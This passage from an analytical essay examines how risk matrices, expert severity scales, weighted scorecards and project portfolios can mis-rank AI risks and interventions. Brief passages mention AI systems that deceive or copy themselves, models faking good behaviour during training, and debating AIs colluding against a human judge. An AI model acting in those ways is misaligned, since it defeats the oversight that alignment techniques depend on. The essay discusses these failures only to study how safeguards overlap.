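This means the worst possible catastrophe gets the lowest priority if its likelihood is in the bottom third, because that range extends down to zero. A catastrophe with a likelihood of 0.001 has a tiny risk on this scale, but the grid puts it in the same cell as one with a likelihood of 0.3. An agency will overrate some negligible hazards if it colours that cell red, and overlook some of the largest risks on the grid if it colours it green.

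The problem is smaller when the lowest category starts above zero. If "unlikely" means a chance of 1 to 10 per cent and "catastrophic" means at least a million deaths, every hazard in that cell has at least 10,000 expected deaths, so a high priority is easy to defend. But many grids give no such numbers and leave users to interpret the words.

Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, reports that people interpret words for probability very differently and tend to treat chances below about 5 per cent as zero. Someone who does this will treat a 1 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe alike, although the expected harm from the second is four times as large. Wall also reproduces a US Army grid that adds weighted scores for likelihood and severity. In the grid, a catastrophe that "almost never" happens scores 2.8, the same as a marginal harm that is "highly likely".

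Severity is often harder to classify than likelihood because one event can have many outcomes. Suppose a cyberattack would probably cost $1 million but has a 1 per cent chance of costing $10 billion. An analyst could enter the most likely cost ($1 million), the average (about $101 million) or the worst case ($10 billion), and each could put the attack in a different severity column. Cox concludes that nobody can classify uncertain consequences objectively, and that two users may give opposite ratings to the same risk.

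### A test on blood infections

Vatanpour and colleagues examined whether Cox's reversal occurs with real hazards. They chose infections from blood transfusions because Canadian health reports gave estimates of how common each one was, mostly among blood donors. Their list had 12 entries, including HIV, hepatitis B and C, syphilis and several common viruses that rarely cause serious illness.

They placed each infection on a grid with six levels of frequency and five of severity, adapted from guidance for the UK's National Health Service. They used logarithmic frequency categories, each covering ten times the range of the one below, because the infections' frequencies differed so widely. They also assigned the severity categories values from 10 to 100,000, so they could calculate each infection's risk and compare it with the colour of its cell.

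The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, close to the minimum of −1, so Cox's condition clearly held. The grid still put no real infection in the wrong category. Epstein-Barr virus, with a calculated risk of 90, was in a medium cell, and everything in the low category had a smaller risk. However, the low category showed severe range compression, because its risks varied a thousandfold, from about 0.003 to 3.

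The middle of the grid was empty, however, so the real data could not test it properly. Vatanpour and colleagues fitted a curve to the 12 infections and used it to generate four more points. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, fell in medium cells. TT virus, a common and mostly harmless infection, fell in a low cell even though its calculated risk was larger than either, at 3 (or 10 according to the fitted curve).

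A different colouring would have prevented this error. The cell that contains TT virus covers frequencies above 0.1 and has a severity of 10, so every risk in it is greater than 1. The generated point with a risk of 0.21 lies in a cell with frequencies from 0.0001 to 0.001 and a severity of 1,000, so no risk there exceeds 1. Yet the second cell has the higher-priority colour. Vatanpour and colleagues describe a remedy from drinking-water planning in Alberta, where numerical scores and their product determine each risk's place in the grid. This removes such errors as long as the scores are about right.

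The severity scores are largely a matter of judgement. HIV has a calculated risk of 0.1, a thirtieth of that for TT virus, even though HIV was then a deadly infection and TT virus is in the lowest severity category. This result depends on assuming that each severity category is ten times as bad as the one below. If each were more than about 23 times as bad, HIV would have the larger risk. The blood study therefore tests the grid against another set of expert ratings as well as against recorded frequencies.

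Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that Cox's problem is real but was limited in practice for these infections. They advise against abandoning risk matrices, and recommend that users check for a negative correlation and treat the matrix as one input to a decision. This advice seems reasonable for an organization with a mixed list of familiar hazards. It is less reassuring for AI catastrophes, because nobody has the frequency data needed to run the same check.

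They also suggest that building a grid can start a useful discussion about what might go wrong. That may well be true, but the evidence that grids lead to better decisions is weak. *The risk of using risk matrices* reviewed 30 petroleum-engineering papers that promote the grids as best practice, and found that they didn't discuss alternatives or weigh pros and cons. JPT's *Risk management*, a summary of research on the grids in the oil industry, reports that the researchers found no published scientific study showing that the grids improve risk-management decisions.

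### A scale with very unequal steps

In their Delphi study of AI risks, published in June 2026, Saeri and colleagues asked experts to divide 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how much harm a risk might do over the next five years. This meant that experts didn't have to put each risk in a single cell. An expert who expected moderate harm but feared a disaster could put 70 points on level 3 and 30 on level 5.

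The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

The researchers defined each level for ten kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, privacy and democracy. The definitions for two of the ten are:

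| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |

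Each step up the financial scale multiplies the loss by a hundred or more. The study's main ranking nevertheless uses mean severity, which treats the steps as equal:

mean severity = 1p1 + 2p2 + 3p3 + 4p4 + 5p5

Here p1 is the probability of level 1, and so on. The trouble with this average is clearest in an invented case where two risks both have a mean of 4:

- Risk A is certain to cause harm at level 4.
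- Risk B has a 50 per cent chance of level 3 and a 50 per cent chance of level 5.

If typical losses are $10 million at level 3, $1 billion at level 4 and $1 trillion at level 5, the expected loss is $1 billion for Risk A and about $500 billion for Risk B. Risk B would still have the larger expected loss with any other values in each level's range. Risk A can't cost more than $10 billion, while Risk B's expected loss is at least $50 billion even if every loss is at the bottom of its level's range.

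Averaging the levels is similar to averaging the logarithms of the losses, so a small chance of an enormous loss has far too little effect on the average. This is a serious defect for a funder who wants to reduce expected deaths or dollars lost, though someone who cares mainly about typical outcomes might accept it.

### What the average hides in the published results

Saeri and colleagues report both the probability of a catastrophe and the mean severity for their top five risks. The figures below assume "business as usual", meaning that organizations and governments continue their current practices and add no further safeguards.

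| Risk | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, and "competitive dynamics" means a race among developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. The two have the same mean severity, but the probability of catastrophe is 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities and 16.6 per cent for competitive dynamics. If a catastrophe costs $1 trillion in both cases, the 4.9-point difference amounts to $49 billion in expected losses.

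The intervals overlap, so this difference may be due to chance. Treating the two groups of raters as independent gives a margin of about 7 points either way, larger than the difference. Some experts probably rated both risks, so the full data would allow a more precise comparison. The example shows how much a tie in mean severity can hide, but it doesn't establish that dangerous capabilities are the greater threat.

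The choice of measure also affects which risks make the top five. AI misalignment, where a system acts against human goals or values, is absent from the table. The study reports that safeguards would cut its probability of catastrophe by 8 percentage points to 9 per cent, which implies that it starts at about 17 per cent, higher than the 12.8 per cent for false information and about equal to the figure for competitive dynamics. A funder who reads only the ranking by mean severity would see false information in fifth place and might overlook misalignment.

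Because they collected whole distributions, Saeri and colleagues largely repair this fault. They have made the data public, so a reader who objects to equal steps can assign a loss to each level and recalculate the ranking:

expected loss = p1h1 + p2h2 + p3h3 + p4h4 + p5h5

where h1 to h5 are the typical losses at the five levels. The study's website makes a simpler correction. MIT's *Severity Rankings* sorts the risks by the catastrophic share unless the user chooses another measure, and MIT's *Severity × Likelihood Heatmap* displays probabilities for all five levels instead of one cell per risk. In this respect the study is a clear improvement on a risk matrix, which would have discarded the information needed to correct it.

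Some range compression remains inside the top level, which has no upper limit. Suppose one risk has a 20 per cent chance of killing 2 million people, and another has a 1 per cent chance of killing 1 billion. The first is more likely to be catastrophic, but its expected deaths are 400,000, compared with 10 million for the second. Rozell warns about the same weakness in rankings of bioterrorism agents, where the highest category for the share of people who fall ill is "more than 20 per cent". A sixth level for deaths above 100 million would help, although experts may find it hard to estimate such remote outcomes.

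The levels may not match across different kinds of harm either. Level 5 includes both a million deaths and permanent authoritarian rule, which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. The researchers also raised the financial threshold for level 5 from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage each year. This left a gap, so a loss of $50 billion has no level.

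The experts' comments show how such ambiguities affected their answers. One participant, considering AI systems that work less well for some groups, asked whether to count all the resulting harm or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. They gave the example of a kidney function formula that is less accurate for some patients, who then miss out on transplants. The alternative may be an expensive blood test that those patients wouldn't get because their insurance doesn't cover it. Experts who answer this question differently will choose different severity levels even if they agree on the facts.

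These choices matter for the study's best-known result, that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues caution that 10 per cent is only a reference point and that small changes in the definitions could move individual risks across it.

### From the largest risks to the best interventions

The study also asked how severe each risk would be with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning that organizations and governments make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address it. The experts expected this to reduce the probability of catastrophe substantially:

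| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

The scenario doesn't specify what anyone would do or what it would cost, so the difference between the columns isn't a reliable measure of tractability. One expert may have imagined voluntary safety tests and another a licensing law backed by inspections. The risk from competitive dynamics falls by more than half, but that doesn't show it is the best place to spend money. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they worried that a figure such as a share of national income would sway the answers without meaning much to the experts. They accept that experts may have had different policies in mind.

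The size of the reductions is also hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that experts may consider some risks easier to reduce, that work on them may already be under way, or that a higher starting probability leaves more room to fall. They can't separate these explanations with their data.

A separate question produced different priorities. All the experts, whatever their specialty, could choose up to three of the 24 risks as the ones that concerned them most.

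| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Competitive dynamics and false information are in the top five for severity but not for concern. Excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own fields may have been more salient, or that the experts cared about harms that the severity scale didn't capture. The change of raters could also explain part of the gap, because only specialists estimated severity. Every risk was a top concern for less than 27 per cent of the panel, so neither list represents a consensus on what should come first.

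Saeri and colleagues say they did not assess how tractable the risks are, which mitigations would work or what side effects those mitigations might have. A funder therefore can't tell from their ranking which interventions to support, although MIT Sloan's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* presents the findings as a list of urgent risks. Saeri and colleagues propose another Delphi study in which experts would rate possible mitigations for effectiveness and tractability.

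## How far do the weights and the list of options decide the winner?

A funder comparing interventions usually has to consider criteria besides likelihood and severity, such as cost, speed and the chance of success. The usual tool for combining them is a weighted sum. Changing the weights can change the winner, as in the UK government's worked example. The winner can also change when the weights stay fixed, because the ranking depends on the scales an analyst chooses for scoring the criteria, as Steele and colleagues (2009) point out in *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making*.

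Suppose a government institute must choose between two programmes for testing new AI models. Programme A would test 80 per cent of new models but needs 18 months to produce its first results. Programme B would test 60 per cent and needs 6 months. The institute gives coverage and speed equal weights and scores both from 0 to 100. The coverage score is the percentage of new models tested. For speed, immediate results score 100, and the analyst must decide how long a wait scores 0.

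| Wait that scores 0 | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | (80 + 25) / 2 = 52.5 | (60 + 75) / 2 = 67.5 |
| 120 months | (80 + 85) / 2 = 82.5 | (60 + 95) / 2 = 77.5 |

Programme B wins on the short scale and Programme A on the long one, although the programmes and the weights are the same. On a scale with equal steps,

value of one unit = weight / range

where the range is the distance between the two ends of the scale. On the 24-month scale, B's 12-month lead is worth 50 points of speed, which outweighs A's 20-point lead in coverage. On the 120-month scale, it is worth only 10 points.

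Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, describe weights as exchange rates between criteria. Under the institute's equal weights, a month is worth 4.2 percentage points of coverage on the short scale but 0.8 on the long one, so a weight has no meaning unless the funder also gives the scale's range.

### Weighting the swing from worst to best

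Swing weighting, which the UK guidance recommends, is the standard repair. To see how it works, add a third testing programme and a third criterion:

| Programme | New models tested | Wait for first results | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 18 months | $10 million |
| B | 60% | 6 months | $9.5 million |
| C | 40% | 12 months | $9 million |

Analysts often score each criterion from 0 for the worst listed option to 100 for the best. This is a local scale, because its endpoints depend on which options are listed. On this scale, Programme C scores 100 for cost, 50 for speed and 0 for coverage.

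If the committee decides in the abstract that cost deserves 60 per cent of the weight, coverage 30 and speed 10, C wins with 65 points, ahead of B with 55 and A with 30. The committee would give up half of A's coverage to save $1 million.

With swing weighting, the committee would instead take these steps:

1. Imagine a programme with the worst listed result on every criterion. It tests 40 per cent of models, takes 18 months and costs $10 million.
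2. Choose the one criterion to move from worst to best. The committee picks coverage, and gives the move from 40 to 80 per cent 100 points.
3. Rate the other moves against that one. The committee finds cutting the wait from 18 months to 6 half as valuable, for 50 points, and saving $1 million a tenth as valuable, for 10.
4. Divide each number by the total of 160. The weights are 62.5 per cent for coverage, 31.25 for speed and 6.25 for cost.
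5. Multiply the scores by these weights and add them up.

Programme B now wins with 65.6 points. A has 62.5, and C falls to last place with 21.9. The committee may care about money as much as before, but only $1 million is at stake in this choice.

The answers also imply that getting results 12 months sooner is worth 20 percentage points of coverage, half of the 40-point gain. A member who would give up only 10 percentage points for that should object at this stage. The objection could change the winner, because A overtakes B if the committee gives the shorter wait fewer than 45 points.

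### Whether people adjust their weights

The repair depends on people giving a criterion less weight when its range is narrow. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges in an experiment and found that participants adjusted their weights less than the theory requires. The paper also introduced an index of the adjustment, which is 1 when people adjust fully and 0 when they ignore the range. The index averaged 0.34 in their results, according to Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, a review that also reports new experiments.

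The wording of the question makes a large difference. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. Monat gives the index for each:

| Question put to participants | Index |
|---|---|
| How important is this criterion? | 0.12 |
| How much is the swing from worst to best worth? | 0.62 |
| How much of one criterion would make up for a change in another? | 0.63 to 0.78 |

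The trade-off question in the last row did best on this index, but it biased participants toward the most important criterion, which they weighted more heavily than they did with the other two methods.

Adjusting with an index of 0.62 does not always change the winner. Monat gives the example of a buyer who puts a 70 per cent weight on price and is choosing among three cars priced within $200 of one another. With local scales and no adjustment, the cheapest car wins easily, although it has the worst fuel economy and style. With an index of 0.62, it still wins by 5.07 to 4.94. The best all-round car comes first only with a larger adjustment.

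Monat's remedy is to fix the ends of each scale without looking at the list of options. The buyer names an excellent price and a terrible one, say $12,000 and $20,000, and the three cars then score almost the same on price. In an experiment with 42 students and staff, this method put the best car first for everyone, and swing weights with local scales did so for 41. The methods differed more in the lower places, where six people's swing weights put the cheapest car ahead of the middle one. Monat treats these six rankings as errors, but the cheapest car cost $100 less and was only slightly worse, so some of those people may have preferred it. Monat had also picked a case where local scales were likely to do badly. The experiment therefore gives little reason to distrust swing weighting for choosing a winner.

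Monat combines fixed scales with plain questions about importance, which most participants found easier. Morton and Fasolo regard such questions as meaningless and refuse to answer them. Their objection still applies when the scale is fixed, because its length affects the exchange rate between criteria. The prices that Monat's participants called terrible ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. With the same weight for price, a dollar counts more than three times as much on a scale from $18,000 to $31,000 as on one from $18,000 to $60,000. Fixed ends are useful, but the person setting the weights still has to consider where those ends are.

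### Splitting a criterion

Weights also depend on how finely the form divides the criteria. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives that the form broke down into three, four, five or six criteria. Objectives received significantly more weight when they were split into more criteria. This splitting bias appeared with several weighting techniques but was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from judgements of whole options.

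A funder could produce the same effect by accident. Suppose two interventions have these scores:

| Intervention | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of AI users | 90 | 40 |
| Research on oversight | 50 | 90 |

With equal weights, oversight wins 70 to 65. The funder then replaces "misuse" with three lines for biological, cyber and persuasion risks, and each intervention gets its old misuse score on all three. If all four lines on the new form have equal weight, misuse counts for three quarters of the total and screening wins 77.5 to 60.

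People make this mistake in real decisions too, even after a warning. *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008) tested whether instruction and training would remove the bias in a decision about regulating a lake and river system. Most of the university students avoided it, but nearly all the local residents still showed it, giving a criterion more total weight in proportion to the number of parts it was divided into.

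The evidence is more mixed than this case suggests. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen, 2001) found that dividing a criterion can raise or lower its weight. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (1998), Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen warn against inferring individual bias from group averages, which tend towards equal weights anyway. That criticism doesn't apply to the lake study's main result, which concerns how many individuals showed the bias.

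Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, looked for such effects in 61 environmental and energy cases. They concluded that the structure of the criteria can substantially influence the weights, but found no evidence that people give every objective equal weight. Field data like these can't fully separate bias from sound judgment, because analysts may divide a subject into more criteria when it matters more.

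One common remedy is to set a weight for each main heading before dividing it among the lines under that heading. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) recommends this, and also recommends asking people for ratios between weights instead of having them distribute points. In the example above, misuse would keep its 50 per cent however many lines it had.

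But the choice of headings can also distort the result. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, collected weights from employees of an electric utility. The weights fitted a model in which people start by dividing the weight equally among the headings at each level, then adjust too little. If the three headings are "misuse", "loss of control" and "administrative convenience", convenience may start with a third of the weight. Jacobi and Hobbs use their model to estimate this bias and correct for it, but a funder would need enough data on the weights to do the same. Choosing headings of similar importance is simpler.

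### When a new option reverses the order of the old ones

The list of options can also affect the result. Suppose a funder has three applications from research centres and gives equal weights to the number of researchers each would train and the number of safety tools it would release. Centre P would train 10 researchers and release 4 tools, Q would manage 6 and 8, and R would manage 2 and 2. The funder scores each criterion from 0 for the worst application to 1 for the best:

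- P scores 1 for training and (4 − 2) / (8 − 2) = 0.33 for tools, an average of 0.67.
- Q scores (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.5 for training and 1 for tools, an average of 0.75.
- R scores 0 on both.

Centre Q ranks first. Then Centre D applies, with 2 researchers and 20 tools. The gap between the highest and lowest number of tools grows from 6 to 18, so Q's score for tools drops from 1 to 0.33 and P's drops from 0.33 to 0.11.

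| Centre | Without D | With D | With D, on fixed scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Q | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| D | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Adding D puts P ahead of Q, although D doesn't win. This is rank reversal, where the order of two options changes when nothing about either has changed. Even R, which is worse than P and Q on both criteria, affects their order. If the funder had only P and Q, they would tie at 0.50, so Q's original lead depended on R.

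The last column uses fixed scales, from 0 to 10 researchers and from 0 to 25 tools. P and Q keep their scores of 0.58 and 0.46 whoever else applies, so a new application can't reverse their order. But their order still depends on the endpoints chosen. On scales from 0 to 25 researchers and from 0 to 20 tools, Q would beat P by 0.32 to 0.30.

Swing weights can also prevent the reversal. If the funder's equal weights meant that 8 extra researchers were worth as much as 6 extra tools, then 18 extra tools should count three times as much as 8 extra researchers. The weights become 25 per cent for training and 75 per cent for tools, and the scores are 0.75 for D, 0.38 for Q and 0.33 for P. D wins, and Q is ahead of P again. By keeping the old weights, the funder had undervalued D as well as reversing the order of P and Q. This assumes that the twentieth tool is as useful as the first, which the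 funder should also check.

### The dispute over the analytic hierarchy process

Rank reversal became controversial because of the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), the mathematician Thomas Saaty's popular method. Its users compare options two at a time on each criterion, rating each comparison from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme preference). They compare the criteria the same way to get weights. The original version then scales the options' scores on each criterion so that they add up to 1.

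Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed in 1983 that adding an option could reverse the order of the others. *A Critical Review of Popular Multi-Criteria Decision Making Methodologies* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2013) reproduces an example from Saaty's later work in which the three criteria have equal weights and the new option is an exact copy of an old one.

| Option | Ratings on the three criteria | Share before the copy | Share after the copy |
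|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 8 | 0.451 | 0.365 |
| B | 9, 1, 9 | 0.470 | 0.289 |
| C | 1, 1, 1 | 0.079 | 0.057 |
| Copy of B | 9, 1, 9 | – | 0.289 |

B ranks first until a copy of it is added to the list, and then A ranks first. The copy takes as large a share as B on the first criterion, where B is strong, so B's share falls from 9/11 to 9/20. A's share on the second criterion, where A is strong, falls only from 9/11 to 9/12.

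Belton and Gear proposed dividing each rating by the best rating on that criterion instead of by the total. Adding a copy doesn't change the best rating, so B would stay ahead of A by 0.70 to 0.67. Saaty and his colleague Luis Vargas answered that the new rule could also produce reversals. In the research centres example, if the funder divides by the best result, Q leads P by 0.80 to 0.75 without D, but P leads Q by 0.60 to 0.50 with it. Belton and Gear replied that the weights have to change when the best result does, the same correction that swing weighting requires. People may find this hard with AHP, since *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* found AHP weights significantly less sensitive to ranges than swing weights.

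Saaty's side also argued that some reversals are legitimate, because the value of an option can depend on what else is available. *Justified and Unjustified Rank Reversal in Decision Aid Methodologies* (Zalkind, 2008) discusses a well-known example from the decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A man in an unfamiliar restaurant chooses salmon over steak because he doubts the cooking. The waiter then mentions that the kitchen also serves snails and frog's legs. The man dislikes both, but he takes them as a sign of a good restaurant and switches to steak.

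Zalkind accepts this switch because the new dishes gave the man information about the old ones. The same could happen with grants. A weak application might reveal that a measuring tool fails on large AI models, and a better application might rely on that tool. The funder would be right to lower the better application's rating, even if it then fell below a rival. By Zalkind's test, a reversal is unjustified if the funder has had a chance to revise every judgement and has revised none, yet the calculation still changes the order.

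If the funder will support only one project, the copy of B fails this test because it adds no information and doesn't change what B would achieve. A copy can justify a different choice when uniqueness itself has value, as with an artwork. Two identical projects may also be worth less than twice as much as one, which is a reason to compare combinations of projects but not to prefer A to B when funding only one.

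AHP now has two modes, and Zalkind notes that the user has to decide which one fits. The "ideal" mode prevents an inferior option from reversing the ranking of other options, and the "distributive" mode allows it. A funder who chooses the distributive mode should be able to explain why a new application makes an existing one less valuable.

### How common rank reversal is

Other methods share this problem with AHP. In *Managing Critical Rank Reversals in TOPSIS*, Shih, Shyur and Hu (2026) review research on TOPSIS, which scores options by their distance from an ideal option and a worst one. They report reversals in AHP, TOPSIS, a newer version of TOPSIS that works with intervals, and VIKOR, another distance-based method. They do not show how often reversals have changed real decisions.

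Voting by rank has the same weakness. In an example from Shin and colleagues, 60 voters rank three candidates, and the candidate with the lowest total of rank positions wins. B wins with 111, followed by A with 122 and C with 127. If C withdraws, A beats B, because 33 of the 60 voters prefer A to B. A grant panel that adds up its members' rankings could therefore change its winner by removing the last-placed proposal.

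Shih and colleagues object that in many published examples, each option is best on some criterion, so each could come first under some set of weights. That is a good reason to be cautious about a narrow win, but it doesn't justify a reversal when the weights stay the same. Shih and colleagues also describe methods that avoid reversals, including SPOTIS, which uses fixed reference points. Its results may depend heavily on who sets those points.

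The AI survey by O'Brien and colleagues avoids this form of rank reversal because its 1–5 scales don't depend on which research areas are listed. Removing one area leaves every other area's score unchanged. Respondents might still have given different ratings if they had seen a different list, and we can't check that by recalculating the published scores.

### Checks on a published scorecard

A reader can test a weighted scorecard in a spreadsheet in a few minutes if the publisher gives the score on each criterion as well as the total. Morton and Fasolo's example of choosing a flat in London can be tested this way. High scores are good on every criterion, so Flat 4's top score on cost means it is the cheapest.

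| Criterion | Weight | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 | Flat 4 | Flat 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 38% | 0 | 50 | 95 | 100 | 50 |
| Closeness | 32% | 100 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Character | 11% | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Space | 19% | 65 | 65 | 100 | 0 | 65 |
| Weighted total | | 55 | 65 | 55 | 38 | 54 |

A reader can test the weights by raising one, shrinking the others in proportion and noting where the winner changes. Flat 3 overtakes Flat 2 when the weight on cost reaches 49 per cent. A buyer who is short of money might well go that high, so the winner depends on the buyer. The test should use only weights that somebody would defend, because an extreme weight on one criterion can make the best option on that criterion win. If one option dominates the rest, as the halt does in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's table, the reader should look for a missing criterion rather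 than vary the weights.

**Merging overlapping criteria doesn't change the winner in this example.** Character and space both describe the quality of the flat, and together they have 30 per cent of the weight. If splitting quality into two criteria doubled its weight, it should have 15 per cent, with the rest divided between cost and closeness in proportion to their original weights. Flat 2 then still wins with 62, ahead of Flat 5 with 56.

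**Dropping an option and rescaling the scores can change the winner.** Flat 4 is in last place, so removing it should make no difference. But it had the lowest score for space, and without it the flats that scored 65 for space score 0. If the weights stay the same, Flat 3 now beats Flat 2 by 57 to 53. Removing Flat 4 cuts the range for space to 35 per cent of its old length and the range for cost to 95 per cent, so their weights should shrink by the same proportions before the reader scales all four weights back up to a total of 100 per cent. Space then gets about 8 per cent, and Flat 2 wins by 61 to 50.

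## Can interventions be ranked one at a time?

A funder with correct scores and sensible weights can still choose the wrong set of interventions. Most funders support several projects at once, and together those projects can achieve more or less than the sum of what each would achieve alone.

Suppose AI causes harm by two routes. Half the harm comes from people who misuse AI and half from AI agents that act against their instructions. A funder can afford two of three interventions, which all cost the same:

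- User screening (A) blocks 60 per cent of the harm from misuse.
- An output filter (B) blocks 55 per cent of the harm from misuse, but only in cases that A would block anyway.
- Agent monitoring (C) blocks 40 per cent of the harm from agents.

Alone, A removes 30 per cent of all harm, B 27.5 per cent and C 20 per cent.

| Pair | Separate scores added up | Harm the pair removes |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 57.5% | 30% |
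| A and C | 50% | 50% |
| B and C | 47.5% | 47.5% |

The two interventions at the top of the list make the worst pair. The general rule is

benefit of A and B = benefit of A + benefit of B − overlap

and here the overlap is the whole of B's benefit. Less overlap would help B only up to a point. A leaves 40 per cent of the misuse harm, or 20 per cent of the total, so B can never add more to A than C does.

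The funder can avoid the mistake by rescoring the remaining options after each choice. Once A is on the list, B adds nothing and C adds 20 points.

### Benefits that rise and fall together

Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, showed that two common pieces of advice for spending a safety budget conflict when projects' benefits are uncertain and correlated, which he considers common in practice. One is to choose the set of projects with the greatest total benefit, and the other is to rank the projects and fund them from the top until the money runs out. He found this conflict in priority scores for terrorism, environmental hazards, computer vulnerabilities and business risks, and recommended choosing a portfolio of projects instead, much as an investor does.

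Correlation between projects matters even when they don't overlap. In an invented example, a funder can make three grants. Three of the candidate projects work only if AI models keep reasoning in readable text, and three others work only if they stop. Each outcome has a 50 per cent chance. If it works, a project of the first kind removes 10 units of harm and one of the second kind removes 9, so their average benefits are 5 and 4.5.

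The top three projects on the list are all of the first kind. Together they remove either 30 units or nothing, for an average of 15. Replacing one of them with a project of the second kind means removing either 20 units or 9, for an average of 14.5. A funder who cares only about the average should follow the list, but one who would accept an average half a unit lower to avoid an even chance of achieving nothing should mix the two kinds. Ranking projects one at a time cannot identify that mix as the better choice.

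Correlation matters to every funder when projects are backups for one another. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time, where any one is enough to prevent a disaster. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10 per cent if the safeguards always fail together.

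A less reliable safeguard can be the better choice if it is less likely to fail at the same time as existing ones. Suppose a developer already has a safeguard that fails 10 per cent of the time. If a second has the same failure rate and fails in half of the cases where the first does, the chance that both fail would be 5 per cent. If the second instead fails 30 per cent of the time, but independently of the first, that chance would be 3 per cent.

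Dung and Mai checked seven techniques for aligning AI systems against seven conditions that might make them fail. Training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker model's answers shared almost all their weaknesses. All three could fail, for example, if a model learned early to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer were no easier than producing it. A funder who scored them separately could pay for all three and get little more protection than one would provide.

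They found that debate and representation engineering make a more promising pair. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, which might expose a model that fakes good behaviour but could fail if the debaters collude. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty. It might withstand collusion but could miss a model that fakes good behaviour. Both methods depend on good behaviour carrying over to new situations, and nobody yet knows whether debate fits into the usual way of training AI models.

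Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it can't supply the numbers for a calculation like the one above, because knowing how many weaknesses two techniques share doesn't tell us how often those weaknesses arise. Still, it takes little effort to ask what would defeat each technique, and a scorecard with a single column for effectiveness omits that question.

Scoring whole sets of projects helps only if the scores reflect these connections. The US Navy had a tool that scored portfolios of counterterrorism measures for its facilities. In *Improving Risk‐Based Decision Making for Terrorism Applications* (2009), Cox called it a useful starting point but warned about the limits of any scoring system that ignores interdependencies.

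### Surviving several risks

The value of reducing one risk can also depend on the size of the others. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, studied dangers that could each end humanity. If the dangers are independent, the chance of surviving them all is a product:

overall survival = s1 × s2 × ... × sn

where s1 is the chance of surviving the first danger, and so on. With survival chances of 4 and 40 per cent, raising the first to 9 per cent gives 0.09 × 0.40, or 3.6 per cent overall. Raising the second to 80 per cent gives only 3.2 per cent. A gain of 5 points beats a gain of 40.

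The best way to divide a budget depends on each danger's ratio s/a, where s is the current chance of surviving the danger and a is how much the full budget would increase that chance. The money goes first to the danger with the lowest ratio. Spending on it raises its ratio, and once that equals the next lowest, the two dangers share the rest equally. Suppose $100 million could raise the chance of surviving one danger from 50 to 90 per cent, or another from 60 to 90 per cent. Their ratios are 1.25 and 2, so the first danger gets $75 million before the two split the remaining $25 million.

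| First danger | Second danger | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0 | 54.0% |
| $87.5 million | $12.5 million | 54.2% |
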